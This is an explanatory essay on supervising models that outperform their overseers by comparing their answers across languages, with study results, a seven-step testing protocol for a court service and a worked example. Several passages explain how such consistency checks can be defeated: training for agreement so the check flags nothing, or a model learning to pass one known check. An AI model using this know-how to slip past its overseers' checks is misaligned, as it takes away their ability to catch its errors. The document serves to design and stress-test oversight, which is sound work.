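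If two models learn from different texts that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they agree because both sets of texts describe the same country. That common cause is welcome, since agreement between independent sources is evidence that a factual claim is true. For moral views, a tester can't assume that the common cause is the truth. Hindi and English writers may condemn theft because each has good reasons to, or the Hindi text may repeat what English speakers wrote. An edited model would behave the same way in both cases, so the tester has to examine the training text and find out who wrote it.

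## When is agreement useful for supervising a model that knows more than its overseers?

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, plays far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found mistakes in its judgment by rotating and mirroring the board. Neither change affects who is winning if the position has no pawns and neither side can castle. The researchers tested 200,000 random positions of this kind. Leela scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and for 0.6% of the positions its scores differed by more than 0.25 between versions. In the worst examples, its estimate of the chance of winning changed by up to 69%. Even a beginner can see that when two scores differ this much, at least one must be badly wrong.

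Comparing a superhuman model's answers across languages can expose its moral and legal errors in the same way. But how far a tester can trust matching answers depends on whether a wrong answer would probably have caused a mismatch.

### When a match is evidence

A match across languages is useful evidence if four conditions hold:

- the error the tester fears would differ from one language to another
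- the model draws on at least partly separate sources in different languages
- the prompt fixes the context, so that the right answer is the same in every language
- nobody has trained the model to give matching answers

Misreadings usually differ between languages. Turkish, for example, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". In a Turkish story about a landlady and her male tenant, a model might confuse who threatened whom and blame the wrong person. The English pronouns would distinguish the two, so the English verdict would probably be different.

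Comparing answers across languages can also catch errors caused by a model's weak grasp of a language. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether social media posts and news reports described human rights violations. They gave the instructions in six or seven languages and left the posts and reports untranslated. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, two small open models wrongly reported violations in more than 80% of the items that contained none.

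A single loaded word can change the model's verdict in one language. For example, if the German version of a question about whether to report a colleague uses *denunzieren*, which suggests betraying someone out of low motives, the model may condemn in German what it approves of in English.

Agreement across languages may not reveal a mistaken moral assumption that a model absorbed from English text. Suppose a model has learned from English-language medical ethics that a doctor should tell a dying patient the diagnosis before telling the family. In some countries, many families expect to be told first. If the model applies its rule in every language, its answers will match whether the rule is right or wrong.

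How separate the sources are depends partly on how models retrieve what they know. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that when a model answers a factual question in another language, it first retrieves the answer through English-centred steps and then translates it. Comparing languages will probably reveal the error if the model mistranslates a right answer, but if it never finds the right answer, it may well make the same mistake in every language. The local facts in *MultiLoKo* were less widely shared between languages than the political views in the manifesto experiment.

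### Does voting across languages improve accuracy?

If a model's errors differ between languages, a majority vote across languages should be right more often than a vote among the same number of answers in one language. Researchers have tested this on questions with known answers. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) gave school maths problems to Gemma2-9B, a small Google model. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* used questions about general facts, and *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used graduate-level science questions. The science figures below are for Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over different sets of four languages.

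| Questions | Vote across languages | Vote in one language | At least one language right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 90.8% (11 languages) | 88.0% (English) | Not given |
| General facts | 72.3% (13 languages) | 61.2% (language of the question) | 86.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 51.7% (4 languages) | 53.6% (English) | 70.0% |

The large gain on facts came mostly from raising accuracy in weaker languages closer to that in stronger ones. For questions in Japanese, the vote across 13 languages was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for 13 votes in Japanese. For questions in English, the figures were 74.1% and 70.0%. Someone who already asks in English would therefore gain only about four percentage points.

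On science questions, voting across languages did slightly worse than repeating the question in English for all three models that Gao and colleagues tested. Yet four answers were more likely to include a correct one when they came from four languages than when they were all in English. The languages added information, but it was lost in the vote. The same can happen with local facts, which a model may recall in only one or two languages. On such facts, a method that could choose a minority answer did slightly better than a majority vote.

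In the maths experiment, adding another language to the vote sometimes lowered accuracy. *x1* (2026) reports that a vote across ten languages substantially improved on models' ordinary maths results, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using ten languages and how much from making ten attempts.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) offers an explanation for when voting helps. If the gap between a model's performance in two languages comes from random variation, a majority vote should shrink it when the model is confident in the stronger language, but voting may not help if the gap comes from a bias. The paper's experiments suggest that the gaps are mostly random, which is encouraging, though this result doesn't cover errors that the model makes in both languages.

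### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

The human rights experiment is the closest of these to a legal judgment. Nemkova and colleagues counted the items on which every model in a group gave the same answer in every language. One group had four commercial models and the other had the two small open models. Each dataset had 1,000 items.

| Models | Items | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong |
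|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Telegram posts | 343 | 10 | 3% |
| Commercial | News reports | 376 | 29 | 7% |
| Open | Telegram posts | 53 | 11 | 17% |
| Open | News reports | 29 | 12 | 29% |

Three of the four commercial models were individually wrong on roughly a fifth of the items, so their unanimous answers were much more reliable than their individual ones. But the commercial models were unanimous on only 35% to 41% of items. Unanimity also required agreement across models as well as languages, so we can't tell how much agreement across languages contributed to the reliability.

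The task suited the method because the instructions defined a violation and left little room for moral disagreement. For example, they excluded the destruction of an airbase. Many of the unanimous errors involved items that were hard to interpret, such as sarcastic propaganda or a report of a missile strike that mentioned no civilian victims. The items stayed in their original language, so a model could misread one in the same way whatever language the instructions were in.

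Other tasks give very different figures. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared six models' English answers with their Chinese and Spanish ones, mostly on academic and common-sense questions. Of 11,401 matching pairs, 225 (2%) were wrong. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about partnerships between companies, Gemma3-12B gave the same wrong answer in two languages for 38.8% of pairs and two different wrong answers for another 43.3%. Even if it had answered all the remaining pairs correctly in both languages, more than two-thirds of its matching answers would have been wrong. A tester therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one task or model applies to another.

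### From cultural knowledge to moral questions

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, used the consistency of a model's answers to decide which language to trust. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about particular cultures several times in English and several times in the local language, and treated the language whose answers were more similar to each other as the more reliable. They then translated that language's most typical answer into the other language and trained the model on it. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't require the two languages to agree.

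The researchers tested the model on questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Its score in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. When they picked the trusted language at random, the score still rose to 55.9%, so a little over half of the gain came from choosing the steadier language. Scores in local languages hardly changed on average (45.7% before and 45.9% after), and some fell, such as the score in Hausa, which dropped from 24.6% to 21.3%. The researchers attribute such losses to a lack of training data in these languages.

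This might work for a moral question if the question is what most Indonesians think about divorce. Indonesians know the answer, and Indonesian text is likely to contain it, just as it is likely to contain what people in Jakarta eat for breakfast.

If the question is whether a particular divorce is wrong, no language has the same claim to be closest to the source, so steadiness may be a poor guide. Developers do much of their preference tuning in English, which could make a model's moral answers steadiest in English, whether or not they are right. The method would then translate an English-centric view into Indonesian and train the model to repeat it. Agreement between the languages would rise, and a tester might mistake this for progress.

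### A protocol for testers

A court service might want a model's advice on eviction disputes, including some too complicated for its staff to judge. It could test the model in seven steps.

1. Fix the country and the facts. Each prompt should name the place, the date and whether the question is about law or morality. If it is about morality, the prompt should also say whose standards apply.
2. Check the translations. Bilingual readers should look for changed facts and loaded words. The testers should also reword and repeat the questions within each language, as a baseline.
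3. Have the model reason in each language, and record whether it does.
4. Send disagreements to people, including cases where the model answers in one language and refuses in another. Reviewers may not know the right verdict, but they can often see that the model has confused the landlord with the tenant.
5. Estimate the error rate of unanimous answers on trusted items, which are questions with reliable reference answers.
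6. Plant a known wrong view as a control. The testers could train a copy of the model, in English only, to say that landlords may keep a deposit for any reason, and then run the check on the copy.
7. Seek evidence outside the model, for example from native speakers, court decisions and an examination of the model's stated reasons.

Searching for difficult cases is a better way to find disagreements than sampling at random. In the chess experiments, a search that adjusted positions to make Leela's scores differ found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

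The number of trusted items limits how precisely the tester can estimate the error rate of unanimous answers. If the model gives 100 unanimous answers to trusted items and all are right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 14 of the 100 are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 22%.

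The testers can use the planted view to find out what the check can miss. If the copy repeats the view about deposits in every language, as the left- and right-wing models did with their political views, the check won't detect it. The testers should also make a copy that holds the view only in Hindi. If the check misses that too, something is wrong with the test itself. A view planted at the end of training may spread across languages differently from one the model absorbed in pretraining, so a check that works on the copies might not work on the original model.

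Outside evidence should not depend on the model's answers. Panels of native speakers should give their verdicts before they see the model's, and court decisions are most useful if they came after the model's training ended. Another company's model is a weaker source, since AI judges from different companies often make the same errors.

People can check a model's stated reasons against the law and the facts. Sun and colleagues compared models' written reasoning step by step in different languages. Among answers that matched across languages, the quarter with the least similar reasoning contained 44% of the shared errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Reviewers with limited time could start with those answers. However, most of this pattern disappeared among questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that differing reasons mainly identify hard questions. Comparing reasons is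 also unlikely to reveal a moral assumption that the model applies in every language, because the model would probably give the same reason for it each time. And a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### A worked case

Suppose the court service asks the model 1,000 questions and plans to use its English answers, 200 of which are wrong. Of these errors, 120 are shared across languages and 80 are specific to English. The service flags an answer for review whenever the model answers differently in another language.

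| English answers | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| Language-specific errors | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Correct | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 | 885 |

The check flags a few shared errors because the model sometimes makes a second mistake in another language that changes its verdict. It also flags some correct English answers because the model misreads the same question in another language.

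Reviewing the 115 flagged answers is a good use of reviewers' time because 75 of them are wrong. A random sample of 115 answers would contain only about 23 errors.

Of the 885 answers that pass, 125 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen only from 20% to 14%. Of these errors, 92% are shared, so a better comparison of languages would hardly help. Even if the service caught all 80 language-specific errors, 13% of the passing answers would still be wrong.

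The mix of shared and unshared errors matters much more. If only 20 of the 200 errors were shared and the check caught the same proportion of each kind, about 5% of the passing answers would be wrong. The service can't determine the mix from the flags, so it needs trusted items.

### Do trusted items tell us about harder questions?

A trusted item is by definition a question that somebody can grade. The court service wants to know about questions that nobody on its staff can grade, and unanimous answers to those may be wrong far more often than unanimous answers to trusted items.

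In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested a question-answering system built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, that produced eight answers to each question, all in one language. On a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Using the error rate from the standard set to predict this figure would have underestimated it by a factor of almost six.

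Wang and colleagues also show how to set a threshold for accepting answers so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee assumes that the trusted questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if the later questions are harder.

Testers can reduce this problem in law. They could measure the error rate of unanimous answers at several levels of difficulty. If it rises from 2% on easy disputes to 6% on moderate ones and 15% on hard ones, they should not expect it to be 15% or less on even harder ones. They could also use questions that specialists can grade but the court service's staff can't, and appeals that a higher court decides later. A court's decision settles what the law is, though it doesn't prove that the law is just.

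In ethics, people are most confident about the questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. A model with an English-centric view could answer all of these correctly, because English speakers agree with everyone else about them. Its accuracy on them would be little evidence that it can judge whether doctors should speak first to the patient or the family.

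Estimates of language-specific error may transfer better to complicated cases. A complicated eviction case in Hindi is harder to read than a simple one, but people can still check whether the model has the dates and names right, even if they can't judge its verdict.

Testers can also challenge a unanimous answer without knowing whether it is right. Wang and colleagues had their system search for evidence against its unanimous answers and then answer again. It abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. An answer that changes deserves a closer look, but the system still kept most of its wrong answers.

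### Why training for agreement weakens the evidence

Suppose the model's developer sees the court service's results and trains the model to give the same answer in every language. The training could succeed by teaching the model to repeat its English answers. All 200 errors would then appear in every language, so the check would flag nothing, and the error rate among the answers that pass would rise from 14% back to 20%.

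The training might instead correct the 80 language-specific errors. Agreement would be perfect either way, so the court service couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

Developers can train for agreement. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that greatly increased the agreement between a small model's answers to maths problems in different languages. In maths, researchers can also check whether accuracy has risen. Sun and colleagues warn against using the similarity of written reasoning as a training target, because a model's reasoning can become more similar without getting better.

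Agreement can also rise without training. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, a model chose each answer by a vote across 13 languages. Its answers to the same question in different languages became more consistent, and its improved accuracy could not explain six points of that increase. This is to be expected, since each answer now rested on votes from the same 13 languages. A tester should therefore compare the answers the model gives before any such vote.

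Coherence can nevertheless be a good way to produce answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues had models label examples, as true or false for instance, without any reference answers. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labeled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had chosen.

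On a test of common misconceptions, the method was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. In another test, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was the man's. It was right about 80% of the time, as often as after training on correct labels, while human annotators were right only 60% of the time. This is close to what supervising a superhuman model would require, because the method drew out an ability that the people labelling the data did not have.

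Wen and colleagues knew that the method had worked because the bloggers had stated their gender. Without that information, the labels' coherence would have proved little, since the method had selected them for it. The method also failed in the test with poems about the sun. The researchers say that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its principles as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the limits. It shows that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. A model trained on a lot of text about common misconceptions may meet that condition. For moral questions, though, the views that fit together best in mostly English text may simply be the ones its writers shared.

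Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's forecasts, using prompts as a simple stand-in for training. They told GPT-4 to begin each forecast by writing down the opposite question and then to answer both together, so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 1. The share of questions on which the sum missed 1 by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share on which rewording the question moved the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

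That rise is only from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, and the researchers call it a small bit of evidence. But GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. Its violations fell from 52.6% to 37.1% on opposite questions and rose from 30.8% to 41.3% on reworded ones.

This is disappointing for someone who wants a consistent forecaster, but it helps a tester, because a check that nobody has optimised for can still find errors after the model has learned to pass another. A court service could keep some of its checks secret from the developer, including some of the languages. Secret languages would offer less protection if the model had learned a general habit of repeating its English answers, since it could do the same in languages the developer never used for training.
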